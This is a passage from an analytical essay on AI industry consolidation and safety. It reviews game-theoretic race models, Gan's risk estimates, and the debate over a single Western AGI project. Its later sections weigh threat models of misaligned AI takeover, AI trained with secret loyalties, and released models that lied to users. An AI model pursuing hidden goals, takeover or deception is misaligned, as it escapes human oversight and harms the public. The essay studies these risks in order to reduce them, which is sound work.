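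SpaceX, which had no frontier AI project of its own, absorbed xAI in February 2026. Musk ran both companies, so he kept control of xAI's project, which is still racing other developers. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Musk expected the next model, Grok 5, to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

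SpaceX also bought the coding tool Cursor in 2026 and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (DevOps.com, 2026). Cursor trained some coding models but was not a frontier developer, so the purchase left the number of frontier developers unchanged. It could still strengthen xAI by giving it more customers and more data on how programmers work. Many of Cursor's customers used it to run models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the purchase could make it harder for competitors to reach those programmers.

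### Splits that added developers

These deals removed at most one independent developer, while people who left OpenAI created two, of which Anthropic was the more important. According to Harrison Dupré's *The Proposal*, Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and had led the teams that built the predecessors of GPT-4. He left with several colleagues in late 2020, and they founded Anthropic the following year. According to a New York Times report quoted by Willison (2023), he and other researchers had first asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and left when that failed. In 2023 the board offered Amodei Altman's job.

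Anthropic shows why it is hard to say whether a split makes the world safer. Outside groups now give it the best safety grades, and its founding gave researchers who disagreed with OpenAI a place to work. But it is also OpenAI's closest competitor. If Amodei had stayed at OpenAI and won the argument, there might have been one careful developer instead of two racing each other. If he had lost, OpenAI would have faced less competition but might have been no more careful.

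The other split followed a merger that OpenAI refused. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) said that in 2017 and 2018 he had demanded either control of the organisation or its merger into his car company, Tesla. Altman, Sutskever and their colleague Greg Brockman refused, and Musk quit. This is only OpenAI's side of the dispute. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later launched xAI as a competitor. Accepting the Tesla deal might have prevented this, although researchers who did not want to work for Musk could have left to start their own company.

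The crisis of 2023 led to further departures. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief and briefly its interim chief executive, now runs Thinking Machines Lab (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Neither company is among the main frontier developers, so these departures have not yet added a competitor to the race.

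Splits are common partly because a merger cannot make researchers stay. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor. Investors have also given well-known researchers large sums to start companies that had no product yet. A merger that many staff dislike is therefore likely to produce at least one new company, which may start with some of the most experienced people in the field.

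### How many developers there are now

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the most systematic recent count, finds that the number of developers at the "AI Economic Frontier" rose from two to eight in three years. The eight include large technology companies and AI specialists from the United States and China. Developers rarely stay at the frontier for long, because a better or cheaper model usually replaces theirs within a few months.

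The OECD defines this frontier as the highest model performance available for a given price, a measure that André and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Markets*. A model can therefore qualify without being among the most capable. If the best model scores 60 points and another scores 40 but costs a tenth as much, both are on the frontier as long as nothing better is available at the lower price. The rise from two to eight shows that more companies offer competitive products, but not that all eight are equally close to building AGI. Far fewer developers lead when models are ranked by capability alone.

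The OECD also counts the developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding, whatever their quality or price. There were nine in January 2024, two months after the merger talks, and 47 in April 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic had merged and nothing else had changed, there would have been eight in January 2024. At the average rate of growth since then, a new developer would have brought the count back to nine in about three weeks. But that developer would probably not have been comparable to Anthropic, since most of the 47 do not reach even the economic frontier.

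These are net figures, so new companies have more than replaced any that mergers removed, but the numbers might have risen further without acquisitions. Google's purchase of DeepMind is the only one of these deals that removed an independent competitor close to the highest capability, and DeepMind's research continued inside Google. The deals have mostly given more resources to developers already in the race.

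New companies may not keep making up for mergers. The OECD warns that a few suppliers control the chips and data centres that developers need. In 2023 three companies had 74% of the global cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Lack of time could be an even greater obstacle. Anthropic took about three years from its founding to release a model that rivalled OpenAI's best. If AGI is two years away, a company that researchers founded today in protest at a merger would probably catch up too late to replace the developer lost in that merger.

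## Three economic models of whether fewer competitors means more safety

No past merger has removed a leading AI developer while everything else stayed the same, so nobody has seen whether the remaining developers would become more careful. Researchers have instead used game theory to work out what each developer would choose if it expected its rivals to pursue their own interests too.

In three economic models, having fewer competitors usually lowers the risk of a catastrophe, such as AI escaping human control. Depending on the model, fewer competitors can mean a longer lead for the developer in front, more resources for safety, or less to gain from arriving early. But an economist who worked on one of these models has also built another, in which going from three competitors to two makes things slightly worse.

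### How a lead buys safety

The formal argument for having fewer developers goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several developers race to build the first powerful AI. Each developer's skill at building AI, called its capability, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins.

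Safety slows a developer down. Each developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. For example, a developer with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a less capable developer with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4. Once a developer has won, only its safety level affects the outcome.

A developer's enmity, e, is how much it minds losing. A developer with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other developers, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

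Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The runner-up has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, so its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

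With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2. Losing is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to make the cut. The chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

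The number of developers affects the risk by changing the typical lead. When capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the leader's average lead over the runner-up is a third of the range with two developers and a quarter with three. If the range and the enmity are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two developers and 75% with three.

The effect behind this average depends on which developer leaves. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the weakest or the strongest leaves, the top two are still 0.25 apart and the chance of disaster stays at 75%. Only the runner-up's departure lowers it, to 50%, by widening the gap to 0.5. The average of the three cases is 67%.

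A merger of the top two would have at least the same effect as the runner-up's departure. A merger of the second and third could do the opposite. If pooling their resources raised their capability from 0.5 to 0.65, the leader's advantage would shrink to 0.1, and the chance of disaster would rise to 90%. Armstrong and his co-authors compare races with different numbers of developers, whose capabilities are independent of one another. They do not model such mergers.

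They nevertheless conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number. They also suggest reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. In their model, this can lower the risk more than removing a team does. With three teams and a range of 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 75% to 53%, whereas removing one team reduces it only to 67%.

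Enmity can fall without a merger. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), developers promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less to them because the winner keeps less. If every developer pledged half the prize and valued the donations as highly as its own profits, effective enmity would halve, giving the same fall to 53%.

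A longer lead may not make everyone safer if the competitors are very hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that a trailing state usually waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. A bitter and capable rival might not wait. Merging the top two American companies could therefore affect a third American company and a Chinese one differently.

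### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 1 and a capability range of 2, so skill matters more than in the examples above.

| What each developer knows | Chance of disaster, two developers | Chance of disaster, three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
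| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% |

Developers that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell whether they are in a close race. Once capabilities are public, close rivals know that a small cut in safety could decide the winner. Failed merger talks could therefore do harm, because two companies might learn how close they were and then go back to competing.

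But if enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for developers to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own. With two developers, and range and enmity both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when they know each other's capability and 78% when each knows only its own.

The case for mergers is also weaker when each developer knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because having more developers then lowers the risk. Only weak developers cut corners under these conditions, and a weak developer is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 5, going from three developers to two nearly doubles the chance of disaster, from 1.6% to 3%.

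The result on information also depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect the outcome too. Competitors who learn each other's capabilities may then find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut corners, or that they are close and cut more. In this model, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only if small leads are very likely to decide the race. Frontier developers today are between the public and private cases, since public rankings cover their released models but not their unreleased ones.

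### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on budgets, which Armstrong's model leaves out. In its model, each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. The paper finds that when the same total is split among more companies, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

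As an example with invented numbers, suppose the industry has 12 units of compute and staff. Three companies with four units each might each put three into speed and one into safety. The industry then puts nine units into speed, and the winner has done one unit of safety work. Two companies with six units each would be under less pressure and might each put four into speed and two into safety. The total for speed falls to eight, and the winner has done two units of safety work.

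In this example, the winner does more safety work for two reasons. Each company spends a larger share on safety, and each has more to spend because the industry no longer pays for three separate safety programmes. The second gain would be smaller if the companies already shared their safety research.

A fixed pool describes a merger better than an exit, after which some of the chips may leave the race.

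The economists also find that companies may race even when AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing." A company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. Success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a catastrophe is worth −20 to each company. Winning the race has an expected value of −5, so neither company would want to build AGI if it had no rival. But losing to a rival has an expected value of −10. Each company therefore races, although both would be better off if neither did.

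Making the catastrophe worse would not stop them. If the harm were 200 instead of 20, winning would be worth −95 and losing −100, so winning would still be better by 5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar result, in which the risk of catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides whether to race. The risk cancels out less fully if a company thinks its own AGI would be safer or more dangerous than its rival's.

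In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off, but it races anyway. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe after AGI arrives less likely if the number of companies is below the critical level, and more likely if it is above.

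The intuition is probably that a company with a valuable prize in sight spends some of the extra money on safety to protect it. A company in an overcrowded race mainly wants to stop someone else from winning. It also knows its rivals have become richer and faster, so it has more reason to spend the money on speed.

If mergers left two large companies, a government subsidy for their compute might make AGI safer, while the same subsidy for eight companies might make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests that governments "limit the number of competitors and then offer support". But the critical number depends on how much each company values winning and how much it fears a catastrophe, both of which are hard to measure.

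The Harris School notes that the model would explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development, because companies would behave this way when there are more of them than the critical number. However, executives who believe their own company is safer than its rivals would behave the same way however many companies were competing.

The three economists list consolidation among several policies that can improve welfare "in some environments". Another is to add a cautious public developer, which could encourage private companies to be more careful.

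### Why two competitors could be worse than three

Polborn, one of the three economists, had previously reached a different conclusion about small numbers of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that a single developer is safer than several, but that the risk is highest with two competitors and falls with each additional one.

In this model, developers choose how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but a catastrophe happens if any developer loosens them past some unknown limit. The risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions, so a developer that is stricter than its rivals loses business without making anyone safer. As a result, all developers end up with equally loose restrictions.

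Developers stop short of loosening their safety precautions further because the gain may not be worth the extra danger. When competitors are level, loosening improves a developer's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors. This fraction is zero for one developer, 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. It falls after two because a small advantage is less likely to beat every rival when there are more of them.

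Polborn considers a case where the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and small advantages matter a lot. His formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 39% with three and 35% with four. These are the best outcomes that competition can sustain. A worse one is also possible, because if all the others are as lax about safety as possible, each developer will be too. A single developer takes no risk, because it wins anyway.

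In Polborn's model, a fall from three developers to two raises the risk by about three points, whereas the other three models generally associate it with a lower risk. Polborn's developers do not share a pool of resources, so a merger gives nobody more to spend on safety. They also all face the same unknown limit, so removing one developer does not remove a chance of failure.

Polborn's model fits a market in which several AI products compete for customers, and Armstrong's fits a race that ends when the first powerful AI appears. In both models, a single developer is safer than two, but a merger that leaves two companies may not bring any of that benefit.

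### Gan's estimate for two, three and four developers

The most detailed model is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which quantifies a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three developers that each devote half their compute to capability research get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

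In Gan's model, each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research. It always spends 5% on safety and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year's worth removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. Slowing capability research gives safety research time to catch up, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months. In Gan's main scenario, the extra safety knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra months raise it.

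Developers keep slowing down until another month of delay is no longer worth it to them. Gan writes this condition as:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three racing developers |
|---|---|---|
| V | How much danger one more month of delay removes | 8.3% a month |
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Cost of waiting one more month for any payoff | 0.25% a month |
| κ | How much a month's head start improves the odds of winning | 0.075 |
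| π | The winner's prize as a share of everything the developers have at stake | 0.5 |

V measures the fall in cumulative danger, which Gan converts into a probability separately, so 8.3% does not mean 8.3 percentage points.

The term Nr combines impatience with the fact that others share the danger. A developer gets the full benefit of reaching its own payoff a month earlier, but with three developers, it considers only a third of the danger its speed adds for the whole industry. So delay must remove three times as much danger before the developer accepts it, which gives 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%.

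The term κ(N − 1)π represents the pressure to beat rivals. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The pressure grows with the number of rivals to take the prize from, N − 1, and with the size of the prize. With three developers, the term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, which is ten times the other term. The two terms add up to about 8.3%.

A rule that set the same pace for every developer would remove most of this pressure, because nobody could gain on a rival. The industry would take into account all the danger it creates, and would accept any month of delay that reduced that danger by at least 0.25%.

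| Developers | Danger that a month of delay must remove | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five, racing | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

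In Gan's model, going from three developers to two reduces the risk by 22 points, but going from five to four does not change it. When there are four or more developers, they already spend everything but the 5% for safety on capability research, so an extra rival cannot make them go faster. If the model is right, one merger in a crowded industry would do little by itself to reduce the risk.

Several changes that keep all three developers would reduce the risk about as much as losing one. The chance of catastrophe would be 49% if a head start improved the odds of winning only half as much, 54% if every developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, and 47% under a common rule that delayed the end of the period by at most 12 months. The strictest common rule would reduce the risk far more, but it would almost stop capability research for years.

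Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common rule's pace if each immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, because nobody could get ahead. In practice they would publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

### One developer leaves, or one nearly stops

OpenAI could keep its promise to stop competing by halting its research, without closing or merging. Gan's model lets us compare a developer that leaves the contest with one that stays in but nearly stops its research. In both cases, there are initially three developers and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

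| What one developer does | Research by the other two | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 50% of compute each | 75% |
| Cuts its research to 10% of compute | 46% each | 68% |
| Cuts its research to 5% | 44% each | 65% |
| Cuts its research to 0.06% | 35% each | 57% |
| Leaves | 11% each | 53% |

Gan counts the danger differently when a developer leaves than when it nearly stops, so the small apparent advantage of leaving is not a like-for-like comparison. To isolate the effect on incentives when a developer leaves, Gan divides the industry's danger between the remaining two, so each carries half instead of a third. The entire fall to 53% comes from those two slowing down. They slow because each now considers half of the danger it adds, and because each has one fewer rival.

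A developer that nearly stops but stays still accounts for a third of the industry's danger in the calculation, and almost all of that third disappears. The other two each still consider only a third of the danger they add, so they slow much less. If all three spent 35% of their compute on research, the chance of catastrophe would be about 71%. The fall from 75% to 71% therefore reflects the rivals' response, and most of the remaining fall comes from the restrained developer's own caution.

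Gan also considers a version where each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, however many there are. This seems more realistic for an exit, since a company that shuts down and stops training models also stops creating danger. With Gan's numbers, two racing developers would then require a month of delay to remove 7.5%, only slightly less than the 8.3% for three. They would spend about 35% of their compute on research, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 56%.

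With this way of counting, leaving and nearly stopping have almost the same effect. A developer that wants to reduce the danger can therefore stop its own research instead of closing or merging, which would influence its rivals little more. The result also weakens the claim that developers race much less when there are fewer of them. Above three developers, competitive pressure falls slightly with each new one, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

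If the prize is large compared with what each developer keeps anyway, rivals slow down when one developer does. If the prize is small, they speed up in response to a minor slowdown. Gan's main scenario is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so a very small slowdown has no effect on rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic and, according to the Harris School, expect competitors to slow down when one company convincingly commits to being careful.

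Neither of Gan's experiments models a merger. Each developer keeps its own compute when the number of developers changes, so a departing developer takes its chips out of the race. A merged developer would have twice as many chips as either had before. In Gan's equations, it could keep the same pace by devoting half as large a share of its compute to research, and it would have no reason to go faster because revenue from customers does not affect decisions in the model. A real company that had just paid for a rival's data centres, however, would want to use them.

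### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% figure for three developers is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half of their compute on research, and chose κ to produce that share. The model's results are the changes from that starting point. They should not serve as forecasts, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative.

Competition has a smaller effect under other starting assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5–10%. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed pace, because they would go faster even without a prize to win. The calibration also fails if the period lasts less than about 13 months.

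All the models simplify how developers behave. Gan's developers choose one pace at the start and keep to it, so they cannot respond when a rival pulls ahead. Armstrong's developers also choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers can change their speed at any time, and pausing together can be stable when the danger is high enough.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave in line with Armstrong's model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position in a short race and the opponent's behaviour affected how much risk the player took. But these results came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment kept the competitive structure the same, so it did not test whether people take fewer risks when they have fewer rivals.

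### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a rival system that could detect or stop a misaligned one. In Armstrong's model, the first AI determines the outcome, and the losers' systems have no effect. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors assume that a catastrophe harms all companies equally. Polborn and Gan allow several advanced systems to exist at once, but if one causes a catastrophe, the others cannot limit the damage. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the losers' systems matter only as an additional source of danger.

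The models also leave out the danger that a misaligned system is harder to stop when its nearest rival is further behind. In Armstrong's model, a longer lead is purely helpful because it gives the leader room to be careful. In Gan's, it improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize.

The models also assume that developers can achieve safety with enough effort or time. In Armstrong's model, a developer that chooses full safety faces no risk. In practice, more effort or time would help only if the developer's methods could reveal an AI's hidden goal.

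The models can still help with one part of the question, which is how competition affects the chance that someone builds a misaligned system that tries to take over. The risk of a single-system takeover is that chance multiplied by the chance that nobody stops the attempt. If every catastrophe in Gan's model is such an attempt, going from three developers to two reduces the chance of an attempt from 75% to 53%. Losing a developer then raises the risk of takeover only if it makes an attempt at least 1.4 times as likely to succeed, for example by raising the chance of success from 50% to 71%.

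In Armstrong's model, a smaller increase in the chance of success would cancel the safety benefit. With enmity and range both set to 1, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 67%, so a rise in the chance of success from 50% to just over 56% would be enough. In Polborn's model, a fall to two developers has no safety benefit.

The omissions would matter little if the first advanced system immediately gained a decisive strategic advantage, because the best protection would then be to make developers more careful. They matter much more if progress is gradual and close competitors could resist a takeover.

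In Armstrong's model, increasing the leader's advantage from 0.25 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. If the larger advantage also raised a misaligned system's chance of taking over from 50% to 75%, the overall risk of takeover would stay at 37.5%.

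## The proposal for a single Western AGI project

Merging every Western AGI project into one would go much further than any deal or promise so far. The idea has had some official support. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* that this view was gaining influence in US politics. Such a programme could just add a competitor to the existing private developers, whereas a fully centralised project would replace them.

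In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined what centralising Western AGI development would change. They define centralising as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. Either would need heavy involvement from the US government and might amount to nationalisation. They treat the West as mostly the United States, because Google DeepMind has most of its data centres there and they assume AGI will come too soon for developers outside the US and China to matter.

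In the published discussion of the note, one reader argued that rules strict enough to restrain several companies would amount to centralisation, because a single body would decide who could train what. Davidson answered that the note uses the word only where a single project does all the pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data). A regulator that approves each company's training runs would therefore not count as centralisation.

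### Racing within the West

A single project would have no Western rival to beat, but Davidson and Hadshar expect only a modest benefit from this. The government could instead limit racing between several companies through regulation, for example by requiring approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. Competition can also encourage safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Teams inside a single project might also still race each other.

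One reader saw little sign that competition encouraged safety. The reader argued that companies had mostly published safety research with no direct use in products, and that sharing a real solution to alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) would give valuable secrets to competitors. In 2025 the same reader added that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers used them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on consumers, and had become more worried about racing, but doubted that an ordinary government-led project would do much better. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

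Economic models of the race make a single developer safer than two, but they leave out what people might do with a monopoly.

### Would China slow down or speed up?

A Western merger would not end the race with China. It could ease that race by giving the United States a longer lead, since a country that is far ahead can slow down later without being overtaken. Pooling compute is the obvious way to gain that lead. But China might respond by pooling its own compute, and the merged project might be slower than its backers hoped. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

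| What happens | Months until US AGI | Months until Chinese AGI | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US keeps several projects | 24 | 30 | 6 months |
| The US pools its compute and China does not respond | 18 | 30 | 12 months |
| Both countries pool their compute | 18 | 24 | 6 months |
| The US project gains no speed and China pools its compute | 24 | 24 | None |

If China does not respond, the United States can pause for a year without falling behind. AGI then arrives in month 30, the same month as if several US projects used up their six-month lead. The merger does not delay AGI in this case, but it moves six months of work to the end, when researchers have nearly finished systems to study. This could be a benefit, because Davidson and Hadshar consider safety work particularly valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence.

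If each country pools its own compute, the US lead does not grow, and everyone has six months less to prepare. If pooling does not speed up the US project, the US loses its lead.

The hopeful result is most likely if China lacks the chips to respond and the US government merges the companies efficiently. American leaders must also know how far ahead they are and be willing to use the time, but a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. The result would be worse if China could merge its developers faster than the United States, or if it tried to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. Davidson and Hadshar think racing between the two countries would probably intensify.

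A reader asked why China should react to how the United States organises its projects, when the threat to China comes from the AI's capability. Hadshar answered that a US government that put all its resources into AGI would signal to China that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the United States meant to dominate. A merger for safety would send a different message, but she thought a merger to beat China was much more likely.

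The harm from alarming China depends on whether it is already racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that it did not yet appear determined to do so. If they are right, an American national project meant to win a race against China could cause China to start racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how supporters of racing see the choice. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. But suppose the dangers of war and loss of control cut the lone racer's payoff to 2.5 and the payoff when both race to 1. A country now does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (3 instead of 2.5), and by racing only if it expects its rival to race (1 instead of 0).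 Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. In it, a single national project does harm simply by convincing the rival that the country is racing.

Katzke and Futerman also identify a problem with a long lead. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, a country that is clearly losing has more reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project finishes than one that still thinks it can win. The lead that gives American developers time to be careful could therefore make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues have some doubts that a country would attack, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would be greater if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

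### Is one project easier to protect from theft?

Theft of model weights would erase most of a developer's lead and give a powerful system to people who might run it without safeguards. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and probably more money and government help to protect the weights. But it would be a more attractive target, and spies might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready.

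A single project might not be smaller than the companies it replaces. Hadshar gave the example of a government that wants to beat China and so replaces three companies of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000 people. Spies would then have more than three times as many people to bribe or deceive.

The best reply in the discussion is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack on a single project has a 50% chance of success. With three projects, attackers must divide their efforts, so the chance might fall to 33% for each, but the chance that they steal at least one set of weights would rise to about 70%. To match the single project, each of the three would have to reduce its risk to about 21%.

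Hadshar agreed that a single project would probably be more secure, but argued that several projects only need to be secure enough. She expected that the US government could protect two to five projects at the fourth level of a five-level security scale, and perhaps at the fifth, which is meant to resist the most capable states. If she is right, the number of projects matters less, but it still matters somewhat, because three projects with a 5% risk each have a combined risk of 14%.

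The comparison also depends on whether projects are matched by date or by capability. At any given date, a merged project might have a more capable model that was more worth stealing. A reader argued that it was fairer to compare projects at the same level of capability, where the merged one would have better security. Hadshar accepted that her reasoning on this point was somewhat confused, but still expected China to try harder against a national project, for the same reason that China might speed up its own research.

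### Concentration of power

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising is probably bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have the resources of all the companies it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell access to its best models, because it wouldn't need them to keep customers from switching to a competitor. It could sell weaker models at high prices and keep the strongest for itself.

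The project would also be closer to the US government. A president has limited time, and can supervise one project more closely than five. That might sound reassuring, but it would make the project and the government less independent of each other. A small group that controlled both could use the AI to seize power permanently. It might train the AI to have secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases towards the group's interests, and there would be few outside experts to discover them. (Competition carries a smaller version of this risk, because a chief executive can use a fierce race as an excuse to skip checks.)

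Good design could limit these dangers. The government could forbid the project from lobbying or investing in the media, and could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But Davidson and Hadshar had not seen a plan that seemed nearly robust enough. A monopoly with great power might ignore rules it no longer liked, whereas a company cannot decide to stop competing if its survival depends on it.

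They are very uncertain about this conclusion. They call their work a rough research note, and say that centralising could either increase or decrease the risk of an AI takeover. They also say they could be wrong if regulation fails to restrain Western companies, if China can't keep up, or if it is only possible to secure a single project. They think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

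They reject the argument that the rising cost of training will lead to centralisation anyway. If training AGI cost $100 billion and brought in $250 billion, two projects could share the revenue and both make a profit. The government could also become heavily involved through contracts with several companies, as it does in defence.

### Each project as a draw from an urn

A reader of the note thought it had missed an important argument for centralising, which compares building AGI to drawing from an urn that holds every system people might build, some aligned and some misaligned. Each project draws one system. If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, the world should make as few draws as possible and inspect each one carefully. With a 5% chance of misalignment per draw, the risk of at least one misaligned system is 5% for one project and 23% for five independent projects.

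Having more projects would create more chances of building a misaligned system even if developers did not race. Racing increases the risk further because developers cut corners, which makes each system more likely to be misaligned.

It does depend on attack being easier than defence. The reader argued that it is, because people are easy to kill, a few well-chosen threats might be enough to gain control, and engineered diseases are hard to stop. On this view, having an aligned system three months before someone else builds a misaligned one gives little protection.

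Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to get alignment right, and that she was more worried about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson added that one responsible company could help everyone by sharing an alignment method, showing by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or developing safety practices that other companies could afford to copy. The reader gave these a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk, and doubted that a company would share its alignment method, given how valuable it would be.

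A simple model of the disagreement assumes that each project independently produces either an aligned or a misaligned system, and that all the systems appear at about the same time. The systems take over if all of them are misaligned, but if some are aligned, those may stop the others.

| Projects | Chance that each system is misaligned | How often aligned systems must stop misaligned ones for several projects to be safer than one |
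|---|---|---|
| Two | Any | More than 50% of the time |
| Five | 60% | More than 43% of the time |
| Five | 5% | More than 78% of the time |

Adding a second project lowers the risk of takeover if an aligned system would beat a misaligned one more than half of the time. This holds whatever the chance of misalignment, because the second project is as likely to build an aligned system when the first has failed as it is to build a misaligned one when the first has succeeded.

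With five projects, the urn argument is stronger when misalignment is unlikely, because a single project would probably be fine and the other four mostly add chances of failure. When misalignment is likely, a single project would probably fail, and the others add chances of a rescue.

Davidson thought that at current capabilities, and for the next few years, one good project would do more good than one bad project would do harm. He expected that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. If so, the case for fewer projects becomes stronger as AI advances, but by then a merger would also concentrate far more power.

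### Would a single project be slower?

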